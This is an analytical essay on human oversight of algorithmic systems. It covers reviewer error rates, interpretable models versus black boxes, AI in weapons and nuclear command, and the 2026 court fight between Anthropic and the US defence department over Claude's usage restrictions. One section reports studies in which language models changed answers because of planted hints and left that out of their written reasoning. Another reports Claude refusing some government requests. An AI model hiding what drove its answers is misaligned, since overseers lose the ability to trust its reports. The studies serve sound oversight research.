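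Green argues that agencies should improve or abandon any algorithm they don't trust without frequent overrides. This goes too far as a general rule. The bird classifier in the table above was right only 73% of the time alone, but people using it reached 90%, higher than either managed separately. His procedural proposal is stronger. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its form of oversight works, and get public approval before starting. This would extend the testing required under the fourth view from the system to the people who check it.

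### Who takes the blame

Oversight can also shift responsibility onto someone who had little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator takes the legal and moral blame when a complex system fails, which protects the system's reputation.

Green's example is the first known wrongful arrest in the United States based on a facial recognition error. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a match that was plainly wrong. The technology companies blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigation and disciplined two officers. Yet the chief and the companies had put the system into use, and the chief had said that it was wrong 96% of the time.

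The officers could have investigated more carefully, so they weren't blameless. But punishing them leaves the same system in place for their successors. The fourth view can be abused in this way because it requires a named person to answer for a system. If that person is a clerk who has two minutes per case and can't suspend the system, the rule provides someone to blame without making anyone safer. The rule works better if the named person is a manager who can change the workload, the threshold or the product.

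### When review adds errors

Reviewers can also turn correct outputs into mistakes. Suppose a system handles 20,000 yes-or-no cases and makes 100 errors, or 1 in 200. A reviewer corrects half of the errors but also overrides 1% of the 19,900 correct outputs. She removes 50 errors and adds 199, so the total rises from 100 to 249.

Let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and *w* the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overrides. She reduces the number of errors only if

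*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*.

With these figures, the reviewer would do more good than harm only if she wrongly overrode fewer than about 1 in 400 correct outputs. With her override rate unchanged, she would do more good than harm if the system were wrong in more than about 1 in 50 cases. As a system becomes more accurate, its reviewers have to wrongly override a smaller share of its correct outputs to remain useful.

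The calculation changes when a missed error and a wrong override cause different amounts of harm. If the system's errors are all missed cases of sepsis, a wrong override may mean only an extra blood test. If a missed case counts as nine times as bad as a wrong override, the reviewer prevents 450 units of harm and causes 199. An institution can therefore let one person override an output when the override is the cautious choice, and ask for more evidence when the override could do serious damage. A judge would need more evidence to overrule advice to release a defendant, for example, because wrongly detaining someone does serious damage.

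### Better ways to review

The same reviewer can do much better if the institution organises the work differently. The table applies her error rates to four arrangements, counting all errors equally. It assumes that 80 of the system's 100 errors are among the 2,000 cases where its confidence is lowest, and that a second reviewer would be equally accurate and make mistakes independently of her.

| Arrangement | Errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Errors remaining |
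|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| One reviewer checks every case | 50 | 199 | 249 |
| One reviewer checks the 2,000 least certain cases | 40 | 19 | 79 |
| One reviewer checks every case and a second must confirm each override | 25 | 2 | 77 |

Checking 2,000 cases instead of 20,000 in the same number of hours also gives her 20 minutes for each case instead of two, so she should catch more than half of the errors among them. But nobody looks at the other 18,000 cases, which contain 20 errors made with high confidence. The MASAI trial avoided this problem by having a radiologist read every scan.

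A second reviewer helps only if she judges the case independently. If she signs whatever her colleague has decided, the total goes back to 249. Green mentions that some agencies already have supervisors approve overrides, and says researchers should evaluate this practice.

A reviewer who records her own answer before seeing the system's can't simply adopt the system's answer. Green cites experiments in which this improved people's use of algorithms. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested both orders with 70 US doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors scored 75% with ordinary reference sources, 82% when they judged first and then saw the AI's analysis, and 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance, though doctors who saw the AI's analysis first did better on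 the final diagnosis and next steps.

This trial measured how much doctors gained from advice that was mostly good, so it doesn't show which order is better for catching bad advice. It also found that the doctor's answer can influence the AI's. When the doctor went first, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of the cases examined, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A hospital that wants two separate opinions should keep the doctor's answer from the AI until both have finished.

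**Showing uncertainty.** Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that displaying a system's confidence made no significant difference on average. A more recent trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, had better results. In it, 72 physicians worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained serious planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light accuracy rating averaged from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

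The true benefit could therefore be small, and the trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. Using other models to provide the warning still makes sense, because a model that is confidently wrong is unlikely to flag its own mistake, but this method will miss errors that all the models share.

**Planting errors.** A hospital could measure automation bias at work by adapting the trials that exposed it. It would mix known errors into a reviewer's ordinary caseload, count how many she catches, and remove the rest before they affect a patient. It should also count how often she overrides correct AI outputs, or a reviewer who objects to everything would score well. A small test gives only a rough estimate. If she catches 25 of 50 planted errors, her true rate is probably between about 36% and 64%. The planted errors must also resemble real failures,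 because a reviewer who spots absurd doses may still miss a plausible wrong diagnosis.

An institution can call its reviewer a safeguard once tests show that she prevents more harm than she causes. She is most likely to pass if she has information that the system lacks, forms her own opinion, has time to examine each case and can refuse an output without penalty. She also needs regular practice at making the decision without the system. Until then, the institution should give the system no more authority than it would if nobody were checking.

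## Must a system's reasons be understood before it is trusted?

A physician reviewing a program's recommendation could catch mistakes more easily if she could see how the program arrived at it, but often she can't. Opacity is the general term for people's inability to follow how a system reached its output, and an opaque system is called a black box.

In 2009, the philosopher Paul Humphreys defined a process as opaque to a person who doesn't know every part of it that matters for assessing its result. The same program can therefore be opaque to a judge and clear to the engineer who wrote it. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), Durán and Jongsma reserve the term "black box" for systems that no person or group could examine closely enough to work out their inner states.

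Jenna Burrell distinguishes between opacity that comes from secrecy, from a lack of technical training, and from the scale and complexity of machine learning. A company can end secrecy by publishing its formula, and an institution can hire someone with the training, but neither helps much when a neural network has billions of adjustable values. Wood and Rebera (2026) add in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that developers may retrain a model within weeks, before anyone has finished reviewing the previous version.

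### Explanations added afterwards

People often respond to a black-box model by building a second, simpler model that imitates it and presenting the imitation as an explanation. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that institutions should instead use models that people can follow directly, which she calls interpretable.

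A model that explains a system by imitating it can't match the system everywhere. If it did, the institution could use the imitation and discard the original. Suppose the two agree in 90% of cases. In the other 10%, the explanation accounts for a decision that the system didn't make. The institution can find those cases by comparing the two outputs, but it is harder to notice when both models give the same output for different reasons.

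Rudin's example is a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data, so a second model built to imitate the first could use race and still reproduce most of its predictions. A defendant who took the second model as an explanation of the first would conclude that his race had counted against him, although the original model never used it. Rudin thinks ProPublica made this mistake when it concluded from its own model that COMPAS depended on race. ProPublica also found a gap in false alarm rates, but that finding doesn't depend on the same inference, because anyone can count false alarms without knowing how COMPAS works.

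Explanations can also leave out too much. Some image classifiers come with a heat map showing which parts of a picture most affected the output. Rudin gives an example in which two heat maps of one dog photograph, one explaining the label "Siberian husky" and the other "transverse flute", look essentially the same.

### A rule list that matched COMPAS

Rudin's best-known example of an interpretable model predicts whether a defendant will be arrested within two years:

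1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On records from Broward County, Florida, this list had similar rates of correct predictions and false alarms to COMPAS, which uses more than 130 facts. An algorithm called CORELS found the list by minimising

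(share of training cases misclassified) + *λ* × (number of rules).

The value of *λ* sets the penalty for each added rule. If it is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when the rule cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list would take impossibly long, so the algorithm uses theorems to rule out most lists in advance. It finished this search in under a minute.

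Matching COMPAS is a weak standard, since COMPAS was right only 65% of the time in Dressel and Farid's comparison. The list's advantage is that people can see its flaws. It predicts arrest for every 19-year-old man, even one with no record, and a defence lawyer can ask whether being young and male is a good reason to jail someone. A judge can also see that the list ignores the seriousness of the current charge. According to Rudin, COMPAS ignores it too, and many judges may not know this.

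Short forms are also less likely to contain clerical mistakes. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with about 3% of forms with three entries.

COMPAS is opaque mainly because its owner keeps it secret. Its documentation suggests that people could follow the formula if they could see it. Rudin argues more broadly that even a truly complicated model seldom predicts much better than a simple one when the data are a table of meaningful facts. In a 2018 credit-scoring contest, the organisers asked for black boxes with explanations attached, but interpretable models did just as well. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Being able to interpret the results helped her team more than the choice of algorithm did, because they could find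 problems in the data.

She expects this because many different models can be about equally accurate on the same data, as the research on predictive multiplicity found, and a large set of good models probably includes a simple one. But it may not always include one. In the US survey of children's lives, complex models barely improved on a single fact, but in the Dutch competition on births they did much better than a simple demographic model.

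Rudin suggests two rules. The stricter one would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The weaker rule is easier to defend because it would require little extra work and would let a court or hospital see how much accuracy it would gain by using the black box.

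### Images and text

A short list of rules can explain a prediction based on prior offences, but not one based on pixels, because a single pixel means nothing on its own. For images, Rudin describes a neural network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of its training pictures. It might classify a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because the head, throat and feathers resemble those of sparrows in the training set. These resemblances determine the output, so they aren't an explanation added afterwards. Such networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on.

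This only partly supports her claim. A radiologist could see which earlier scan a shadow resembled, but nobody could fully follow the complicated function the network used to measure resemblance.

Her argument is weakest for text. She wrote before today's language models, and no short list of rules can answer a doctor's open question. Wood and Rebera consider large language models opaque in principle as well as in practice. A hospital could still limit a language model to tasks that people can check. For example, the model might extract a patient's age, temperature and recent operations from the notes, a nurse could confirm them, and a simple scoring system could then calculate the risk.

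### Treatments that nobody can explain

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. *“Just” accuracy?* recounts the philosopher Alex John London's argument from gaps in medical knowledge that accuracy matters more than explanation. In his view, opaque decisions were common in medicine before AI.

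A plausible explanation can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed this theory was false.

The comparison with drugs has limits. A tablet contains the same compound in every hospital, but a model's accuracy can change with the patients and the records, as happened with Epic's sepsis alarm. Drug trials also measure what happens to patients, while many tests of AI compare its output with old records. London's argument therefore supports trusting the software in the MASAI breast screening trial more than a model that has never been tested in such a trial.

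Durán and Jongsma defend opaque systems with a theory called computational reliabilism. On this theory, a doctor is justified in believing a system's output if the system is reliable, meaning it gives trustworthy results most of the time. She doesn't have to follow its process herself. Evidence of reliability includes comparisons with known solutions and experiments, checks that a result isn't an artefact of the model, the system's history of success and failure, and expert judgment.

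They also argue that if a second algorithm explains the first, people need a reason to trust the second, which may be just as opaque. This is a good objection to explaining a black box with a model that imitates it, which Rudin also rejects. It doesn't apply to her rule list, which needs no second algorithm.

Durán and Jongsma accept that a justified belief doesn't settle what to do. If a reliable algorithm detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. They disagree about which mistake would be worse, and explaining how the algorithm works wouldn't resolve that. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) replied in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that they found some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still saw reasons for fear.

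Some philosophers have called it a "lethal prejudice" to prefer an interpretable medical system to a more accurate opaque one. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) defend interpretability in *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI*, partly because clinicians may prefer systems they can interpret. An alarm helps patients only if doctors act on it. Suppose an opaque alarm would save ten lives a year if doctors acted on every alert, and an interpretable one would save eight. If doctors act on half of the opaque alarm's useful alerts and three quarters of the interpretable one's, the opaque alarm saves five people and the interpretable one saves six. Hospitals would need to measure whether their doctors behave this way, and doctors might act on more of the opaque alarm's alerts if it had a good record.

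### When it is rational to defer

Lange rejects the track-record argument for simply adopting a more reliable system's answers, partly because of the system's opacity. People may assume that a successful system has already considered everything they know. An AI system also gives few of the signs, such as hesitation, that might warn them about a human expert. A doctor who replaces her own reasons with an unexplained verdict is left with no reasons.

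Lange therefore treats a reliable system's output as a strong reason to be weighed alongside other reasons. His rule is to defer by default but allow exceptions, and he thinks few current systems qualify for it. To qualify, a system would need sustained accuracy, continuing checks and a way for users to detect when an exception applies. Narrow medical imaging systems that have passed rigorous trials come closest. Distrust of a system without such a record can be rational.

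His exception for facts that the system probably didn't include is particularly hard to apply when the system is opaque. Suppose an alarm gives a patient a 6% chance of sepsis, and the doctor knows that the patient has just had chemotherapy, which in this example doubles the odds. If the alarm's estimate leaves out the chemotherapy, the patient's real chance is about 11%, above a treatment threshold of 10%. If the estimate already includes it, the chance is still 6%, and adjusting it would count the chemotherapy twice. To avoid this mistake, the doctor needs to know whether the alarm uses chemotherapy as an input, but she doesn't need to follow the whole calculation.

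### The written reasoning of language models

Many language models now write out a chain of thought, step-by-step reasoning that comes before the answer. This reasoning is generated text and may leave out something that changed the answer, so it can be an incomplete explanation even though anyone can read it.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning acknowledged hints that influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a suggestion that a professor favoured one answer. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that when a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) says the 25% figure applies only to some types of hint.

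Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the answer in a written hint. A language model judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was only weakly related to model size.

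Young also classified the same cases by searching for telltale phrases and then sending the unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, single judge | Acknowledged, phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data tag attached to the question gives this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
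| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key gives this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods' results differ most for the hint that gives a professor's opinion. The single judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint, whereas the phrase search counted any mention of a professor's opinion. Any single percentage for the honesty of a model's reasoning therefore depends heavily on how honesty is defined. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice the earlier one, perhaps because his hints were more explicit, the model had changed or his judge was more generous.

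The user may not see the reasoning. In a rougher keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to this kind of test, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It adds that reasoning may mention a hint that had no influence, for example when a model compares its finished answer with the hint. The first point is fair, since any explanation leaves something out. But if a hint changed the answer, reasoning that omits it leaves out an important part of why the model chose that answer.

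For a hospital, an AI system's written reasoning is more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. A doctor who sees that it gives the wrong age for a patient has found an error, but reasoning that looks flawless may still fail to mention that the diagnosis came from a colleague's guess elsewhere in the notes.

### What the explanation is for

Much of the disagreement comes from people wanting explanations for different purposes. Developers want to find errors, and an imperfect explanation is good enough for that. Rudin mentions a network that looked for pneumonia on X-rays but relied on the word "portable" on the image, which identified the type of machine. If a heat map highlights the word, developers can cover it and see whether the output changes, and a false lead wastes only a little of their time. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate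 explanations can improve people's understanding of a black box, and this example supports that claim. Durán and Jongsma also accept transparency as one sign of reliability, so the two sides largely agree here.

A person refused a loan can't run such tests, and a false explanation could be worse for her than none, because she might spend a year paying off a debt that had no effect on the decision. A legal right to an explanation does little for her unless the explanation is faithful. Rudin's argument is strongest in cases like this, especially for bail, where a simple model already does as well as the secret one.

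Patients often need reasons other than an explanation of the algorithm. Durán and Jongsma point out that a patient choosing a treatment needs to hear about the options, risks and side effects, which a doctor can describe without that explanation. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* argues that disputes over ending treatment often arise because families don't know whether doctors think the treatment can't work or want to save resources for someone else. The hospital can and should tell them which, however it arrived at its prognosis. That is harder when no person made the decision. Blackman, who reviewed the arguments on both sides, finds the case against opaque systems compelling when they act autonomously, but not for medical AI in general.

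Doctors also want to know when a system will fail, and tests can't cover every situation. A description of the system's inputs is often enough to tell them. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, imagine two patients with identical readings at one moment, one getting worse and the other recovering. A model that uses only the current readings must give them the same prediction. A doctor who knows this can look at the trend herself. Reading a model doesn't reveal every failure, though. If police in Florida began arresting people for offences they used to ignore, Rudin's rule list would become less accurate even though its rules stayed the same. Only new data would show the problem, so interpretable models need monitoring as much as opaque ones do.

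The hardest cases arise when the most accurate system is opaque and the people it affects have a strong claim to know its reasons. Suppose an opaque model for allocating donated livers would save 85 of every 100 recipients, while a published points system would save 80. *“Just” accuracy?* argues that procedural fairness requires explainability in decisions about medical resources, and on that view a patient who is refused a liver should be able to learn why. London's emphasis on accuracy favours the opaque model, because it would save five more recipients. Rudin would first ask whether a better points system could save them too. She accepts using black boxes to find out how accurate a system can be, so the hospital could study where the two systems disagree and revise the points system before deciding whether it has to choose between them.

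## Who decides the limits: autonomous weapons and nuclear command

A developer knows how it trained a system and where the system tends to fail, while the institution that buys it knows what work it needs done. When they disagree about what the system may be used for, one of them has to prevail. In 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War, went to court over such a disagreement about Claude, Anthropic's language model.

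US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the defence department allowed work such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, the department demanded a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

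### Two restrictions with different grounds

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive accepted that fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no person involved, might prove critical to national defence (Amodei, 2026). He did not object to them in principle, but said that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power" them. He said he had offered to work with the department to improve the systems' reliability, and that it had not accepted.

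Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) makes clear that the surveillance restriction rested on rights. The US government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. More accurate AI would make this more intrusive. Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, but fixing that would not have removed the main objection.

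Evidence could end a restriction based on reliability. If a model misidentified targets less often than trained soldiers in the same conditions, people who would use AI wherever it outperforms humans would have little reason to keep the restriction. The surveillance restriction is closer to Weizenbaum's principle, because it applies however well the machine performs. Anthropic also has a stronger claim to be heard on weapons than on surveillance, since it knows its model's failures well but has no special authority on Americans' rights. Yet Amodei's statement gives no figure for how reliable Claude is at selecting targets, or how reliable it would have to be, so readers can't tell from it when the weapons restriction should end.

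### The department's case

The department argued that an elected government decides how to use force within the law, and that a company selling it a tool should have no say. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its executives had suggested that officials who needed an exception could phone for permission in real time. A commander under missile attack could not wait for a company to answer. Having more suppliers makes this harder, because a commander whose systems contain five companies' models might have to remember five lists of forbidden uses.

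Anthropic replied that operational decisions belong to the military and that its two exceptions concerned only broad areas of use.

The department also argued that a tool that may refuse an order is itself unpredictable. In his memorandum justifying action against Anthropic, Michael warned of "a black box controlled by a hostile party". The Justice Department told the California court that the restrictions could leave the military uncertain how it could use Claude and risk disabling its systems during operations, according to Reuters' *US judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklisting in AI safety dispute*. Claude had already refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages that described violence, according to the opinion site PJ Media. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer,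 notes that Anthropic later resolved those problems.

Both sides were therefore arguing from uncertainty about how the system would behave. Anthropic feared that Claude would attack when it shouldn't, and the department feared that it would stop when it should act. Suppose that in 1,000 simulated missions, a model wrongly refuses 20 orders and attacks the wrong target 10 times. Its developer retrains it to refuse less often, and it then wrongly refuses five orders but attacks the wrong target 25 times. Each version makes 30 errors, so which is better depends on whether one thinks a wrong attack is worse than a failed mission. Tests could measure these error rates but, for the reasons Rudner gave, they couldn't establish which error is worse.

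The department's argument about predictability applies more to Claude's training than to the contract. The California court found that Anthropic could not enforce its usage terms technically or see how the department used the model, so the terms could not make Claude stop mid-mission. A refusal learned in training could make it stop, even if the parties deleted the restriction from the contract. The department told the court that it feared hidden changes to the model regardless of its contractual rights, which is a reason to test each new version for refusals. The department and its suppliers already test each version before use with prompts that imitate real tasks, though these tests can miss rare failures.

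### Two rulings under two statutes

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, and in March he did so under two statutes. Each designation went to a different court.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
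| Statute | Section 3252 of the code on the armed forces | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Did the government retaliate against Anthropic's speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, held that section 3252 concerns covert acts such as sabotage. Anthropic had argued openly about contract terms, and the department could give no grounds for suspecting that the company would sabotage its own model. The government had also dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude after delivery, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin concluded that officials had punished the company for publicly criticising them and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She added that the department was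 free to choose another vendor.

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote the majority opinion in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the statute also covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation, and that the majority held Anthropic does this when it trains Claude not to perform certain tasks. The majority saw "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions, but held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the Associated Press report *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, carried by myMotherLode. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern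 about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to PJ Media, she read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", which suggest deliberate subversion rather than a manufacturer openly building limits into its own product. Her concern that the majority's reading is too broad is reasonable, because developers commonly train language models to refuse some requests. The department would still have to show that excluding a particular company was necessary for national security.

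The D.C. Circuit treated the California case as different from its own and did not reject that decision, and Lin's injunction remained in force, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The department can therefore exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, but the government-wide ban remains blocked.

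On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

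Neither ruling settles whether Claude, or any rival, is reliable enough for an autonomous weapon, because neither judge needed to estimate how often a model would attack the wrong people. Lin had to decide whether the government had followed the law and respected Anthropic's rights. She recorded the company's belief that Claude could not yet do the job reliably, but did not have to decide whether that belief was correct. Katsas had to decide whether Hegseth could reasonably see a risk of the kind the statute describes.

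The law of war requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and to take feasible precautions, so a weapon that confused the two often enough would be unlawful to use. Calling a use lawful still leaves someone to measure how often the weapon makes that mistake and decide what rate is acceptable.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The directive doesn't ban such weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

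The directive doesn't require a person to approve each target. A commander might exercise judgment by choosing the area, time and type of target before launching the weapon. Under the directive, the appropriate level of judgment depends on the weapon and the circumstances. This flexibility is sensible for equipment that ranges from missile defences to drones, but it makes compliance hard for outsiders to check.

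The testing rules require developers to test the hardware and software, then the whole weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request an operator's input, which is a form of deferral. Developers must retest it after changes, including those that result from machine learning. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them.

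The senior review doesn't apply to some supervised defences, such as guns that protect a ship from incoming missiles, and the deputy secretary can waive it when the military need is urgent. The directive sets no maximum error rate. The department judges the evidence for its own weapons, whereas a medical device company must satisfy the FDA.

Testing a weapon is especially hard because an enemy will adapt and search for whatever makes it fail, whereas patients don't try to fool a hospital's sepsis alarm. A camouflage pattern that confuses a vision system might appear in only one of 10,000 random test scenes, but it could appear in every battle once the enemy discovers it. The failure rate in tests would then be a poor predictor of the rate in war.

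If the department follows its directive, an autonomous weapon that used Claude would first have to pass these tests, even if a contract allowed the use. The two sides may therefore have disagreed less about the need for evidence than about who should judge it. Anthropic wanted to keep its restriction until it was itself satisfied with the evidence, and the department wanted its own judgment to be enough.

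### Nuclear command

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was valuable as an agreement between rivals, but it created no legal duty and no means of checking compliance. It also left open how far AI could influence the decision by analysing warnings, assessing intelligence or ranking the options shown to a leader.

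In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, calling for human control and oversight. The United States and Russia voted against it. Such resolutions do not bind states, so it expressed a widely held view but could not force nuclear powers to change how they build their systems. A vote against the resolution doesn't show that a government wants machines to launch nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States had promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

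The need for human control is easier to defend than any particular estimate of a system's reliability, because there are so few real cases to base an estimate on. No country has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack, so engineers must use simulated attacks to test whether a warning system would recognise a real one.

In one false alarm, in September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged the report false, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve many more. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. Petrov had spotted what Meehl would have called a broken leg, but we can't tell from one case how often officers would be right.

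Suppose a system detects every attack and gives one false alarm every ten years. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, an alarm that day has only about a 1 in 275 chance of being real. In a crisis where the daily chance of an attack is one in 1,000, the same alarm would be right almost 80% of the time. A leader cannot learn from any record of past attacks which of these probabilities is closer to the truth. Reducing false alarms would help, but showing that they occur no more than once in 1,000 years would require about 3,000 years of operation without one.

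A land-based missile can travel between Russia and the United States in about 30 minutes, and one fired from a nearby submarine can arrive much sooner. Detection and analysis use up part of that time, so a president might have only a few minutes to decide. With so little time for reviewers to find errors, human control may mean little more than approving whatever the screen shows.

Supporters of AI can reasonably argue that a program that checked satellite data faster than officers could might give a president more time to think, and might catch a fault that tired staff would miss. But its developers would lack real cases to test it on. The program could help start a war by wrongly confirming an attack, or prevent a response by wrongly dismissing one. An enemy who knew that it might miss an attack might be more willing to strike.

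A government can't introduce AI into nuclear command in stages, as a regulator does with a new drug in medical trials. It can run the program alongside existing systems, without acting on its output, and count false alarms. But it can't let the program make a few small nuclear decisions and correct it afterwards, because nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. Governments therefore can't apply the rule of using AI wherever it measurably outperforms people, because nobody can measure whether it does so in nuclear command.

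### Contract, policy, statute and treaty

Limits on AI in autonomous weapons and nuclear command can come from the vendor, the buyer, a legislature or an agreement between states. Limits from each source are based on different knowledge and last for different lengths of time.

| Limit | What its makers know about the system | Who answers for harm | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's contract | A lot about training and failures, little about secret uses | Vendor, mainly for breaking the contract | The parties renegotiate, or the buyer changes vendor |
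| Buyer's policy | A lot about missions and its own tests, less about training | Commanders and officials | An official changes the policy |
| Statute | Mostly what developers and officials disclose | Officials, to courts and the legislature | The legislature passes another law |
| Treaty | Little about other states' secret systems | States, to one another | States amend it or withdraw |

A vendor can act as soon as it finds a weakness, without waiting for a legislature, but its contract binds only its own customers. OpenAI announced a deal to supply the department just as the department was breaking with Anthropic. A vendor is also a poor substitute for an accountable government, because voters can't remove its executives and US law often protects military contractors from lawsuits over designs the government approved.

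The department has a better claim to decide what its missions require, and its officers can face discipline for misusing a weapon. But it can loosen its own rules quickly. In January 2026, without a vote in Congress, Hegseth ordered officials to include permission for "any lawful use" in contracts for AI services. A future secretary could reverse that order just as easily, or weaken Directive 3000.09.

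Congress is slower and usually knows less about the technology, but a statute can outlast a secretary and apply to every vendor. How much a statute restricts depends on its wording. In the defence act for 2025, Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. That declaration of policy is weaker than a ban with penalties, and it leaves open how much AI may influence the decision itself.

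Only an agreement between states can restrain a rival as well, which matters to a government that fears its own caution will put it at a disadvantage. But inspectors can count missile launchers more easily than they can tell whether software inside a command centre recommends a target or selects it. A treaty can also end sooner than a statute. The United States withdrew from the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles in 2019, six months after giving notice, without Congress having to repeal anything.

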